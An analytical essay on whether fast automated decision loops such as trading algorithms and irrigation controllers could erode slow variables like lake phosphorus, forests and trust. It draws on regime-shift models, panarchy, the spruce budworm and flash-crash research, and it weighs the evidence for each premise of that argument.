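# Fast algorithmic decisions and slow ecological variables

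## The claim and the terms it needs

People depend on soil, fish stocks and public trust in institutions, all of which change over years or centuries. Many of the decisions that affect them now come from automated systems that act within seconds or days, such as trading programs, irrigation controllers and the software that ranks what people read. The worry is that these decisions could degrade soil, fish stocks and trust before anyone notices, and that people would gradually lose control of their circumstances in the process. Ecologists, fisheries scientists and writers on AI risk have each worked on parts of this argument, but no single work seems to state all of it, so some of the links between the parts are inference.

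### A lake fed by farmland

Lake Mendota, on the edge of Madison, Wisconsin, illustrates the ecological part of the claim. Farmers in its watershed put down more phosphorus, in fertiliser and manure, than leaves in crops, livestock and milk. In the late 1990s Elena Bennett, then a doctoral student, led a team that drew up an annual phosphorus budget for the watershed. As Mattmiller reported in *Fertilizer run-off threatens long-term balance of lakes* (1999), about 1.3 million kilograms came in each year and 732,000 went out, leaving roughly 575,000 in the soil. Bennett calculated that even if over-fertilising stopped at once, the soil would need more than 260 years to return to its 1974 phosphorus level.

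Only a little of this stored phosphorus washes into the lake each year, mostly in heavy spring storms, but algae need only a little. The result is eutrophication, an excess of nutrients that causes algal blooms, foul water and a shortage of oxygen that kills fish. Carpenter (2005), in *Eutrophication of aquatic ecosystems*, modelled the movement of phosphorus between soil, water and sediment and found that the phosphorus already in the ground could keep a lake eutrophic for centuries. UW–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005) reports that many lakes were set on this course in about sixty years and would need perhaps a thousand to recover, even under the best circumstances. The thousand-year figure comes from a model, since nobody has observed a lake for that long.

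Mendota's water got worse steadily and visibly. A sudden loss of clarity after decades of clear water is harder to foresee, and it occurs mainly in shallow lakes. In *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) describe how clarity in such lakes often hardly responds to rising nutrients until the water abruptly turns turbid. They add that deeper lakes may respond smoothly. Mendota is 25 metres deep, so it should be treated as an example of how long a store of phosphorus lasts, not of a sudden shift.

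*Regime Shifts* (Rocha, Biggs and Peterson, 2014) describes the flip in steps. Rooted plants on the lake bed absorb nutrients and hold the sediment down. When more phosphorus arrives than the plants can absorb, algae multiply in the open water and block the light. The plants die, the sediment comes loose, and its phosphorus feeds more algae. From then on, phosphorus from the lake's own sediment sustains the algae, and reducing the phosphorus that arrives from farms may change very little. In the shallow Lake Veluwe, one of Scheffer and colleagues' examples, the vegetation collapsed around 1970 as phosphorus rose, and it came back only after phosphorus fell well below the level at which the collapse had occurred.

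Some lakes have recovered from eutrophication after people cut the sources of nutrients, as Carpenter acknowledges. In *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, Schindler (2012) argues that cutting phosphorus inputs is the only method with proven success.

### Slow variables, feedback and thresholds

The lake's water clarity is a **fast variable** because it changes from one season to the next, within the period in which people make decisions about it. The phosphorus in the soil and sediment is a **slow variable** because it changes little over that period but sets the conditions under which the faster variables behave. The self-fertilising cycle is a **feedback**, a process whose result affects its own cause. Some feedbacks amplify a change and others damp it. The rooted plants damp change by keeping the water clear, which lets them grow, while the loose sediment amplifies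 it.

Scheffer and colleagues put the whole mechanism into one equation:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x), with f(x) = xᵖ / (xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here x is the nutrient suspended in algae, which makes the water turbid. The loading a is the rate at which nutrients enter from outside, b is the rate at which the lake loses them, and r is the strength of recycling inside the lake. The function f stays near zero while x is small and rises to one around the value h, with the exponent p setting how steeply it rises. Without recycling (r = 0), the lake has a single resting point, x = a/b, which is proportional to the loading. When recycling is strong enough that the steepest slope of r·f(x) exceeds b, the lake can have two stable resting points under the same loading, one clear and one turbid.

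Scheffer and colleagues hold r fixed. In the table, r instead rises slowly, which is a simple way to represent sediment that grows richer every year. The table describes an imaginary lake in arbitrary units, with b = 1, h = 1, p = 8 and a constant loading of 0.6.

| Recycling r (slow) | Turbidity x of the clear lake (fast) | Loading at which the clear lake turns turbid | Loading at which a turbid lake clears again |
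|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | none, not even zero |
| 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.60 | none, not even zero |

Someone who measures only the water sees turbidity rise slightly, from 0.61 to 0.69, while recycling more than triples. Just past r = 1.84, the clear state no longer exists and turbidity jumps to about 2.4, even though the loading hasn't changed. That value of r is a **threshold**, a value of a slow variable beyond which the system starts to behave differently. The jump is a **regime shift**, a large and lasting change in how a system works that is often hard to reverse. Rocha, Biggs and Peterson count a big change as a regime shift only if different feedbacks have become dominant.

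The last two columns show **hysteresis**, which means that the lake clears at a lower loading than the one at which it turns turbid. At r = 1.0 it turns turbid when the loading rises above 0.66 and clears only when the loading falls below 0.39. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* reports the same feature in a far more detailed simulation, where both states are possible between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day. A lake that turned turbid at 3.7 would need its phosphorus loading cut by about 65 per cent to clear again.

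The third row shows a less obvious threshold. Once r passes roughly 1.46, a turbid lake would stay turbid even if every farm in the watershed stopped sending it phosphorus. The imaginary lake passes this threshold while it is still clear, when its turbidity has changed by about 0.03 since the start.

**Resilience** is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it undergoes a regime shift. A rough measure of it in the table is the gap between the actual loading, 0.6, and the loading that would tip the lake. This gap is 0.15 in the first row, 0.06 in the second, and zero in the last. A run of wet years that raised the loading to 0.7 would have no lasting effect on the first lake but would tip the second. Carpenter makes the same point about real ecosystems in UW–Madison's *Accumulated change courts ecosystem catastrophe*, saying that a shock a system once would have withstood can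 now push it into another state.

Thresholds are much easier to find in equations than in real ecosystems. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers think the concept has little use outside theory because thresholds are so hard to measure. It adds that a single critical point is a simplification where several pressures act together. But it also lists cases with numerical thresholds, such as coastal water, where many fish die once dissolved oxygen falls below 2 millilitres per litre. Rocha, Biggs and Peterson give another example from farmland in dry regions, where a rising water table has little or no effect on crops until it comes within about two metres of the surface and capillary action draws salty water up into the topsoil.

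### Drivers, shocks and what counts as slow

People who write about these systems use "driver", "variable" and "shock" loosely. *Drivers, “Slow” Variables, “Fast” Variables, Shocks, and Resilience* (Walker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) attributes the confusion to writers who do not say where the system ends or whether it includes people, and who mix up variables with drivers. The same looseness appears in *Regime Shifts*, which was published two years later and shares a co-author, Garry Peterson. It attributes the same shifts to gradual change in "underlying drivers" on one page and in "underlying variables" on the next.

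Whether something is a slow variable or a driver depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, so the boundary has to come first. A slow variable lies inside the boundary, where it and the rest of the system affect each other. A driver acts on the system from outside, and the system does not noticeably affect it. A shock is a sudden disturbance, such as a storm, that ends quickly even when its effects last. If the system is only a lake's water and sediment, the phosphorus in the farm soil is a driver, because nothing that happens in the lake alters it. If the boundary also takes in the watershed, the same phosphorus is a slow variable. If it takes in the farmers as well, who may change their practices when the lake begins to smell, the fertiliser rate also becomes a variable. The world market price of fertiliser is a driver in all three cases.

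This matters for the argument about automation because a decision-maker can deplete only a quantity it affects. An irrigation controller, for example, can deplete an aquifer but does not affect rainfall.

Whether a change counts as slow depends on the boundary and on the observer's timescale. Rocha, Biggs and Peterson point out that a forest turning into savanna over a few decades looks gradual to a person but is abrupt for trees that live for hundreds of years. Schindler similarly criticizes lake managers' reliance on short experiments in which researchers added nutrients to bottles and small enclosures. These experiments ended before slow changes in sediment and species could show, so those changes were missing from the findings.

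A few characteristic times illustrate the range. Entries with no source in the last column are order-of-magnitude estimates from general knowledge.

| Process | Characteristic time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automated trade on an exchange | less than a second | |
| One cycle of an irrigation controller | minutes to a day | |
| Fishing trip | a day to several weeks | |
| Fish generation | one year to a few decades | |
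| Forest turning into savanna | a few decades | Rocha and colleagues |
| Watershed soil returning to its 1974 phosphorus level | more than 260 years | Mattmiller |
| Formation of a usable depth of soil | centuries to millennia | |
| Recovery of a eutrophic lake | up to about 1,000 years | UW–Madison |

Whether a quantity counts as slow or fast depends on the ratio between the time it takes to change and the time a person or machine takes to decide. A fish stock is slow for a skipper planning next week's trip, though it changes faster than soil does. Panarchy is a theory from ecology about how layers that change at different speeds affect one another.

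### Decision loops

A **decision loop** is a repeated cycle of measuring, deciding, acting and measuring again. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999), in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, built one around a simulated lake. In each round, a monitoring unit measures the phosphorus in the water, with some error, and fits a forecasting model to the data. Polluters get a running average of the past ten rounds for free and can pay for the newest reading and the forecast. Each polluter then picks the phosphorus input with the best expected return. The inputs add up, random weather scales the total up or down, and the lake responds. A manager sets the price of the information and how strongly people favour whatever recently gave the best return.

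The manager can be a person or, as Carpenter and colleagues note, a learning algorithm. Here, a loop is automated when no person approves each action, though people may still choose its goal, audit it once a year or shut it down. The claim concerns loops that are both automated and fast. This excludes an algorithm that resets a price only once a season, which is slow, and a human day trader, whose decisions are fast but not automated.

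In the simulated lake, phosphorus accumulated in the sediment until a large input set off an outbreak of very high phosphorus in the water. Just before the outbreak, fewer and fewer people were buying the better information. Changing the manager's settings altered how often outbreaks came, but they occurred under every setting tried, so automation cannot have caused them. Carpenter and colleagues offer the model as a metaphor and do not use it to make forecasts.

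### Four premises

With these terms the claim comes apart into four premises.

1. Slow variables set the conditions people depend on.
2. Fast automated loops push on those variables without taking them into account.
3. People cannot track the loss in time to correct it.
4. Such uncorrected loss is a loss of human control.

The first premise extends the point about the lake to soil, fish and trust. It can hold even if some slow variables have no threshold, because a smooth decline can also take away something people need.

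"Without taking them into account" means that the loop neither measures the slow variable nor includes it in its goal. Human planners also leave out slow variables. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the ecological models behind cost-benefit analysis usually omit them because they are so expensive to quantify. Farmers, developers and homeowners with lawns degraded Lake Mendota without any software. The lake's history is therefore not evidence about automated loops, and the second premise needs separate evidence.

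The third premise depends on what "in time" means. In the worked example, the deadline comes before the water flips, at the point when recycling passes 1.46 and cutting the inputs is no longer enough to undo a flip. A community that finds out after the deadline but before the flip can still prevent it, but has no second chance if it fails.

The fourth premise differs from the first three because no measurement can settle it. Human control here means people's ability to detect what a system is doing, decide whether they want it, and change or reverse it. Someone could accept the first three premises and still call the outcome ordinary environmental damage, bad and perhaps permanent, that leaves people as much in charge as before. Whether the damage also counts as a loss of human control depends on how much of that ability it takes away. This also determines whether the claim adds anything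 to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis of Kulveit and co-authors that humans lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their participation.

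## Panarchy and the interaction of fast and slow processes

To judge the claim's second premise, that fast automated loops push on slow variables, we need some account of how the fast and slow parts of a system affect each other. Ecologists often use **panarchy**, the theory that systems of different size and speed are nested and influence one another in both directions. Holling introduced the term in *Understanding the Complexity of Economic, Ecological, and Social Systems* (2001), and a year later he and Lance Gunderson set out the theory at length in the book *Panarchy*.

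### The adaptive cycle

The basic unit of panarchy is the **adaptive cycle**, which Holling proposed in the mid-1980s. Walker, Gunderson and colleagues (2006), in *A Handful of Heuristics and Some Propositions for Understanding Resilience*, describe its four phases:

1. Growth (r): resources are plentiful, structure accumulates and resilience is high.
2. Conservation (K): growth slows, the parts become more tightly connected, and the system grows less flexible and more vulnerable to disturbance.
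3. Release (Ω): a disturbance breaks up the accumulated structure and frees the resources in it.
4. Reorganisation (α): new combinations form out of what is left and what arrives from outside, and one of them starts to grow.

In a forest, growth and conservation take decades, during which dead wood accumulates. A fire then releases nutrients within days. What grows next depends on which seeds survive or blow in and on how much rain falls, so the new forest may differ from the old one. If the fire destroys too much, the land may settle into a poor but stable condition that ecologists call a poverty trap. Walker and colleagues suggest that parts of the Sahel are in one.

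### How the cycles nest

Small, fast cycles run inside large, slow ones. Needles grow and fall on a tree that lives for a century, and the tree belongs to a forest that lasts longer. Panarchy theory names two kinds of influence between these levels.

"Revolt" is change that starts in small, fast cycles and spreads to larger, slower ones. According to Walker and colleagues, this can happen when many small cycles collapse at the same time, or when they are so tightly connected that one collapse triggers the others. For example, fire or insects can cross a landscape where all the trees are the same age, but a patchwork of trees of different ages stops them.

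"Remember" is influence in the other direction, when a large, slow cycle supplies the material from which a smaller one recovers. This material can be the seeds in an ecosystem's soil or the knowledge that a society's organisations and institutions hold. The supply is most dependable while the larger cycle is in its conservation phase. If the larger cycle is collapsing or has only just begun to regrow, the smaller one may recover into something different.

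An older view, **hierarchical confinement**, allows influence only from slow to fast. The usual notation for systems with two speeds makes the difference plain. Let x be a fast variable, s a slow one and ε a small number:

dx/dt = f(x, s)

ds/dt = ε·g(x, s)

Under confinement, x, the insect population, drops out of g. The forest then determines how many insects can live in it, but the insects do not affect the forest. Panarchy keeps x in both equations, so the insects can also change the forest.

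Fast processes can sometimes alter slow variables, as the buildup of phosphorus in the soil around Lake Mendota shows. The claim about automation requires this influence but not the rest of panarchy.

### Insects, foliage and trees

The spruce budworm is a moth whose larvae eat the needles of fir and spruce in eastern North America. *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design*, by Clark, Jones and Holling, treats people and the insect as competitors for the same conifers. Budworms stay very scarce for decades, then multiply rapidly and kill much of the forest. *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, by Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), explained this pattern by separating the fast variables from the slow ones, more than twenty years before the word panarchy appeared. Ludwig wrote the first version of the equations after a one-hour lecture, guided by half a page from Holling's 1973 paper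 on resilience.

| Level | What changes | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Budworm | density | months; up to five-fold growth in a year |
| Birds | what they hunt, though not how many there are | about as fast as the budworm |
| Foliage | complete replacement of the needles | 7–10 years |
| Trees | life span without budworm | 100–150 years |
| Whole system | interval between outbreaks | about 40 years |

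Their method has two steps. The first is to hold the forest fixed and find where the number of insects settles. Budworm density B follows

dB/dt = r·B(1 − B/K) − β·B² / (α² + B²)

The first term is the growth of the larval population at rate r up to K, the number of larvae the foliage can feed. The second is the rate at which birds eat larvae. While larvae are scarce, birds catch them only by chance. As larvae become more common, birds learn to search for them and predation rises steeply. But a bird can eat only so much, and territorial behaviour limits the number of birds, so predation levels off at β. The larval density at which it reaches half of β is α.

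Both K and α increase in proportion to S, the area of branches per acre, because birds search branches rather than acres. The balance between insects and birds then depends mainly on R = αr/β, which compares budworm growth with bird predation. With density scaled as μ = B/α, predation per larva is μ/(1 + μ²), which never exceeds one half. Once R exceeds about 0.5, the budworm therefore multiplies faster than birds can eat it at every low density.

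R is proportional to S, so it rises as the trees grow. Ludwig and colleagues' equation gives the following densities with their field-based values.

| Branch area, as a share of a mature forest's | R | Larvae per branch while birds keep control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 51% | 0.51 | birds lose control; density heads for about 330 |

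One extra percentage point of branch area is enough to take a forest from one budworm larva per branch to more than three hundred. Birds still slow the increase, and the budworm takes several years to become numerous.

The second step is to let the forest respond while the insects stay at their current density. Ludwig and colleagues track the branch area and an "energy reserve", which stands for the health of the foliage. They define M as the rate at which larvae consume this reserve in a full outbreak, divided by the rate at which the trees produce it. If M exceeds 0.25, the reserve cannot settle at any level, and the trees collapse. The field-based value of M is 0.71. A forest can survive about four years of defoliation.

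As the trees die, S falls and R falls with it, until the food runs out and the birds can contain the remaining insects. The outbreak ends at a much smaller branch area than the one at which it began. If the energy reserve is held constant in the equation, that area is little more than 1 per cent of a mature forest's, but Ludwig and colleagues warn that their model fails once many trees die, so the figure should not be taken literally. The trees that grow up afterwards are all roughly the same age. By the reasoning of Walker and colleagues, the next outbreak can spread easily through such a forest, so each revolt may help to bring about another.

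The variables don't divide into fast and slow as cleanly as the table of time scales suggests. In the fitted model, the budworm grows at 1.52 per year and the energy reserve recovers nearly as fast, at 0.92 per year. Only branch area, which grows at 0.095 per year, is clearly slow.

### What spraying changed

Foresters in New Brunswick sprayed insecticide to save the trees. This kept many of them alive but led to what Ludwig and colleagues call a "perpetual outbreak", in which insects, branches and foliage all stay at fairly high levels.

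According to the equations, if spraying holds the number of larvae per branch constant, the trees can survive up to about 118 larvae per branch, roughly a third of what the foliage could feed. Below that density, they keep at least half of their branches and enough needles to support a much larger population of budworm. If the spraying stopped, the larvae would multiply and the trees would collapse. The foresters had prevented the crashes that used to come every few decades, but they now had to keep spraying indefinitely.

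The spraying preserved the slow variable, the forest's branches and foliage, as intended, but the forest could no longer do without the spraying. Phosphorus in the soil around Lake Mendota also rose as the lake's prospects got worse. "Wearing down" a slow variable is therefore too narrow a description of the danger, because a fast loop can also do harm by letting the variable accumulate or by keeping it high. Like the lake's history, the spraying is not evidence about automation, because people ran it.

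The model deserves moderate confidence. Ludwig and colleagues estimated its parameters twice, once from what an experienced naturalist might guess and once from decades of field data, and found the agreement remarkable. The model is good on how outbreaks begin, since the guesses for R in a mature forest (1.1 to 3.8) and the field-based value (0.99) are all well above 0.5. It is worse on whether the trees collapse. The guesses for M range from 0.15 to 0.45, on both sides of the critical value of 0.25, so a naturalist's knowledge alone would not have settled this. Ludwig and colleagues also fed the field data into the equations largely through a bigger computer simulation, which they used as a stand-in for the real forest, so the similarity between the two models' outbreaks is weak evidence about nature. *A model of an Outbreak*, a set of lecture notes, adds that a closely related model has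 a weak biological basis because it leaves out factors such as parasites and disease.

### A heuristic or a predictive theory

The budworm model yields numbers that can be checked in a forest. Panarchy is much less precise, as its originators acknowledge. Walker and colleagues (2006), including Gunderson, call panarchy and the adaptive cycle "heuristics" and write that the adaptive cycle does not fit every system. At two workshops comparing 15 case studies, they developed further propositions, which they describe as too poorly defined to count as formal hypotheses. Allen, Angeler and colleagues, including Gunderson and Holling, reported in *Panarchy theory and application* (2014) that the book *Panarchy* had gathered more than 2,600 citations, but that the complexity of the processes involved made the theory hard to test.

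*Panarchy: ripples of a boundary concept*, written almost twenty years after the idea appeared, reached similar conclusions from a close reading of 42 publications and a computer analysis of the topics in 2,177 documents. It found that the adaptive cycle had attracted the most attention and that tying the metaphor to data remained a challenge.

The most relevant criticism here, made by Cumming and Peterson (2017) in *Unifying research on social–ecological resilience and collapse*, is that the adaptive cycle describes collapse but gives little insight into what causes it. They analysed 17 cases of collapse and identified 14 mechanisms, in five classes, that could explain them. They want researchers to define collapse by quantitative thresholds and to compare rival explanations explicitly. By that standard, calling the loss of a fishery a "release phase" does not explain it, because an explanation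 has to identify a mechanism, such as catches that exceed the growth of the stock.

Work on testing continues. *The adaptive cycles of woodlands, croplands, rangelands, and fisheries* (2024) sets out a seven-step procedure for applying the theory more transparently and reliably. Ghuchani and Fath (2025), in *Thermodynamic exploration of the adaptive cycle*, call the cycle a qualitative model and develop a thermodynamic model to match its four phases. Such a model may make the idea more precise, but it does not show that real ecosystems go through the phases. For now, panarchy is best treated as a source of questions about a system, and the claim about automation should not rely on it for predictions.

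### Sudden cascades and steady wear

In a revolt, the fast variable jumps and changes the slow one, as when budworm multiply and kill the trees. Steady wear is a different process, in which the slow variable changes a little every year while the fast one stays near its usual value. For example, a field can give normal harvests for decades as its soil gets thinner. In the notation used earlier, x barely moves while g stays slightly negative. Steady wear does not require small cycles to collapse together.

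The example in the panarchy literature that comes closest to steady wear is a bog turning into a forest, which Walker and colleagues list as an exception to the adaptive cycle. The bog slowly fills with material and its water level drops until trees can grow there, without a release phase.

The adaptive cycle also attributes vulnerability to a system's own maturing. In the conservation phase, the system becomes fragile as its parts grow more connected and less flexible. The claim examined here is instead about fragility caused by outside decisions, such as pumping an aquifer a little faster than rain refills it. Explaining that requires the theory of slow variables from the lake and budworm models, in which a parameter drifts until a stable state disappears.

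Steady wear may bring a large system to the point where a small shock sets off a cascade, and panarchy then describes how the cascade spreads. Automation might also contribute to the cascade. If thousands of farms ran the same irrigation software, they might all start pumping in response to the same signal, which would supply the synchrony that such a cascade, called "revolt" in panarchy, requires. This role for automation is an inference, since panarchy was developed from ecosystems and societies, without reference to automated decisions.

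"Remember" supports the claim more than "revolt" does. If recovery depends on a store held at a slower level, people can run the store down for years without any visible effect, because nothing draws on it until a disturbance comes. For example, a forest with a depleted seed bank looks healthy until it burns. This is a reason to expect that people will notice some losses too late, as the third premise requires, though field evidence is needed to show how often this happens.

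The idea in this literature closest to human control is adaptability, which Walker and colleagues define as the capacity of the people in a system to manage its resilience. They hold that it determines whether people can avoid crossing into an unwanted condition. A fast loop that left people less able to manage resilience would reduce adaptability, which is close to the fourth premise. But the concept gives no way to distinguish a loss of control from an ordinary management mistake.

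Panarchy gives less support for treating trust as a slow variable that controls resilience than for treating soil or fish that way. Walker and colleagues propose that slow variables control the resilience of ecosystems, but that either fast or slow variables can control the resilience of societies, where fashions and technology may change quickly. They found many published examples of thresholds in ecosystems but few clear ones in social life, and they leave open whether a single framework can cover both.

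## What counts as a mismatch of speed or scale

Almost every system has both fast and slow processes, so the claim about automation needs a way to tell harmful differences in speed from harmless ones. A fir, for example, outlives many sets of needles, and this difference in speed does not harm the tree.

Ecologists use the term **scale mismatch** for a difference in scale that causes harm. *Scale Mismatches in Social-Ecological Systems* (Cumming, Cumming and Redman, 2006) applies it when the scale of an environmental process and the scale of the organisation that manages it fit so poorly that the system stops doing something it used to do, works inefficiently or loses an important part. A machine that decides a million times faster than an ecosystem changes is therefore not an example until someone identifies what the difference disrupted.

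Scale mismatches can be spatial, temporal or functional, and SARAS Institute's *Scale mismatches in social-ecological systems* has a plain example of each:

- Spatial: a river basin crosses administrative borders, so no single authority manages all of it.
- Temporal: oaks and elephants live long and breed slowly, and they need policies that last longer than a five- or six-year term of office.
- Functional: a city grows until it needs more drinking water than the ecosystems around it can supply.

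The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an international survey of the world's ecosystems, counts a response as a temporal mismatch if it is either too quick or too slow. Most of the standard examples are of managers who respond too slowly, but the claim about automation is partly about decisions made too quickly. The literature therefore provides the concept for that claim but little of the evidence.

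### Where mismatches arise

Graeme Cumming, the first author of the 2006 definition, later complained that such categories describe mismatches without explaining how they come about. Cumming's *A mechanistic framework for social–ecological mismatches* (2022) therefore examines the links between four parts of a system: the ecosystem, the people who use it, the public infrastructure, and the people who provide that infrastructure. "Infrastructure" covers rules and institutions as well as roads and water pipes. Five kinds of mismatch arise at particular links, and a sixth affects the system as a whole.

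| Where the mismatch arises | One of Cumming's examples |
|---|---|
| Ecosystem and users | Hardwood trees regrow too slowly for the timber market |
| Ecosystem and rules or infrastructure | A disease or invasive species spreads faster than managers can respond |
| Users and rules | Rules keep people from resources they need for their livelihoods |
| Users and providers | Users demand roads or hunting that managers cannot supply |
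| Infrastructure and providers | Providers lack the money for maintenance |
| Whole system | Information flows slowly relative to the rate at which the system changes |

Cumming would reserve the word "scale" for mismatches that come mainly from differences in size, extent, magnitude or speed. If a community shares the proceeds of a conservation project unfairly, that is bad governance at any scale. By this test, the examples in the first, second and last rows are mismatches of speed.

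The last row is the closest to the claim about automation, though Cumming does not discuss automated decisions. Suppose that irrigation controllers lead farmers to pump more water in total. The water table then falls faster while surveys of the wells arrive at the same pace, so the information becomes slow relative to the change. If the controllers only divide the same amount of pumping into more frequent doses, the water table falls no faster and this mismatch does not arise.

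In *A typology of timescale mismatches and behavioral interventions to diagnose and solve conservation problems*, Wilson, Hardisty and colleagues (2015) distinguish officials in public institutions from individuals who act within the system, two groups that Cumming's "too slow" can conflate. Each group has its own pace, and the ecosystem may be slower or faster than either. For example, an invasive species can spread before officials have diagnosed the problem. The climate is even harder to manage because it responds to policy after a long delay and fluctuates in the meantime, so people struggle to learn whether a measure has worked.

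This separation helps to identify the cause of a delay. In their conference poster *How does correcting temporal mismatches in a California kelp forest…*, Blundell and Baskett use the typology to ask why kelp restoration falls behind what people want. The kelp may respond too slowly, permits may take too long, or research money may come too late. Faster permitting would fix only the second problem.

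To counter human short-sightedness, Wilson and colleagues suggest presenting decisions so that distant consequences stand out, using procedures that state the timescale of each action and consequence, and changing incentives to make short-sighted behaviour less attractive. These remedies suit a farmer who discounts the future, but they would affect an automated controller only through the person who sets its goal. The typology has no separate category for automated decision-makers.

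### Too fast to stop, or too slow to notice

People who describe a system as "too fast for humans" may have either of two problems in mind. The **reaction gap** is the case in which a decision loop acts faster than people can intervene. The **tracking gap** is the case in which a variable changes too slowly or too invisibly for people to notice in time. Each can be written as a condition on a few lengths of time:

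Reaction gap: a < h

Tracking gap: d + c > D

Here, *a* is the time the loop takes to act and have its effect, and *h* is the time people need to notice, decide and step in. In the second condition, *d* is the time before people notice the change, *c* is the time they then need to correct it, and *D* is the time left before correction stops working.

The imaginary lake from the first section shows how the tracking gap works. Its water stayed clear as phosphorus recycling rose from 0.5, but once recycling had passed 1.46, cutting the farm inputs could no longer undo a flip. If recycling rises by 0.04 a year, D is 24 years. If getting farmers to change their practices takes ten years, someone has to notice the problem within the first 14 years, during which the water's turbidity rises by only about 2 per cent.

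The second condition does not include the speed of the loop, a, so fast decisions contribute to a tracking gap only indirectly, by bringing the deadline closer or making the change harder to see. Slow human decisions can do the same, as they did around Lake Mendota. A reaction gap matters little when the damage takes decades, because people who cannot stop an individual action still have years to switch the machine off. The claim's third premise, that people cannot track the loss in time to correct it, is therefore about the tracking gap, and examples of superhuman speed do not support it by themselves.

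Distance, as well as slowness, can cause a tracking gap. Cumming points out that global trade protects communities from local shortages but also makes buyers less aware of environmental damage in the places that supply them. The damage may happen quickly and be obvious to anyone who lives there.

### Algorithmic trading

The best-documented reaction gap is in financial markets, where programs place and cancel orders without a person approving each one. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices and related products fell by more than 5 per cent and rebounded, all within about half an hour. *Superconnected, Complex and Ultrafast* (Galaz and Pierre, 2017) takes these figures from the official inquiry.

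During the flash crash, half an hour was enough time to notice that prices were falling, but understanding why took far longer. According to a comment that Galaz and Pierre quote, the US securities regulator needed more than five months to determine the cause, even with unlimited access to the data. So h was long mainly because people could not tell what was going on.

Other price movements are too short for anyone to react to. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 and found 18,520 moves of more than 0.8 per cent that took less than 1.5 seconds and in which the price ticked at least ten times in one direction without reversing. One of the crashes they show lasted 25 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people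 need about a second to notice a cue and act on it.

Johnson and colleagues also found that the distribution of event sizes changed at about these durations. Among events longer than a second, sizes followed a power law, in which small events are common and larger ones become rarer at a regular rate. When they included shorter events, this pattern broke down at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. They interpret this as a transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. This transition is the main finding of the published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013).

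Their explanation relies on crowding. In their model, N traders watch the last m price movements and choose among 2^(m+1) different strategies. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders act alike. If there are fewer, many traders use the same strategy and buy or sell together. The typical size of a price swing, σ, is then

σ ≈ √[N(1 − N/2^(m+1))] when strategies outnumber traders, and at least

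σ = N·√[(1 − 2^(−2(m+1))) / (3·2^(m+1))] when traders outnumber strategies.

For 1,000 traders who look back over 13 price movements, there are 16,384 strategies and σ is about 31. If the same traders look back over only three, there are 16 strategies and σ is at least 144. Johnson and colleagues argue that a program that runs in milliseconds has to be simple, with little memory of past prices, so the fastest traders crowd into a few strategies. On this account, speed causes trouble by making the traders behave alike. The irrigation programs imagined in the previous section would be dangerous for the same reason, since they would all start their pumps on the same signal.

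The model fits the data, but other explanations might too, and Johnson and colleagues concede that choosing between them may require records of who traded. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, favour a different explanation, that when orders are scarce, a few trades can move the price a long way. Using nearly the same definition of an event, they counted 526 in 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The 2021 count includes 444 in American Airlines shares on a single day in January, during a short squeeze, when traders who have bet on a falling price rush to buy. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event began, which suggests that orders had already become scarce.

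People cancel orders too, so Henrichs and colleagues conclude that it does not matter whether humans or machines are behind the events. They also cite an earlier finding by their group that 60 per cent of the events of 2007 and 2008 were each set off by one large order. Their data record trades and quotes, not who made them, so they cannot rule out a special role for fast programs. Who started an event makes little difference to the reaction gap, which depends on how long the event lasts, and a 25-millisecond crash is too short for anyone to intervene.

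### Was anything slow worn down?

Markets would be an example of the whole claim if fast trading had also eroded a slow variable. The soundness of the banks is one candidate. In Johnson and colleagues' data, the ten stocks with the most sub-second events all belonged to financial institutions, and the events accompanied the slow breakdown of the financial system after 2006. Johnson and colleagues compare these events to the tiny cracks that can appear in an aircraft's fuselage before a piece breaks off.

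They present this as a hint, and it is a weak one, because the banking crisis could easily have caused the rise in events rather than the reverse. If Henrichs and colleagues are right that the events occur when orders are scarce, a crisis that frightened buyers away from bank shares would produce more events.

The other candidate is trust in the financial system, which Galaz and Pierre argue algorithmic trading undermines through **hyperfunctionality**, a disorder in which one part of a system performs its function so excessively that it harms the whole. They compare it to an overactive hypothalamus, which harms other organs by making too much of a hormone. Trading programs make decisions far faster than the rest of economic governance can, and the effects spread because markets are so closely connected.

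The concept is useful because it allows for an overactive controller that causes harm even while meeting its goal perfectly. But Galaz and Pierre do not measure trust before and after any of the episodes they describe, and quick recoveries make lasting damage harder to assume. In April 2013, a false report of an attack on the White House, sent from the Associated Press's hijacked Twitter account, set off automated selling that cut the value of the S&P 500 index by $121 billion, which it regained very quickly. Investors may still have lost some confidence, but showing that would require separate evidence.

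Markets offer one clue about how a reaction gap might lead to a tracking gap. Galaz and Pierre cite an estimate by Nanex, a market-data company, that a one-terabyte disk holds about ten seconds of market data, so a single day would fill more than 2,000 disks. The estimate is old, and Nanex was an outspoken critic of high-speed trading, but it is plausible that faster trading slows oversight by producing more data to examine. Regulators have responded with automated surveillance, and Australia's system uses the same kinds of technology as the traders it monitors.

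### When a difference in speed is harmless

A thermostat switches the heating on or off instantly, while a building's walls may take hours to warm up. This difference in speed does no harm, and a thermostat that took all day to respond would be worse. The thermostat works because it measures what people care about, the room's temperature, and corrects its errors a few minutes later. It also responds to the slow warming of the walls, because that affects the room's temperature.

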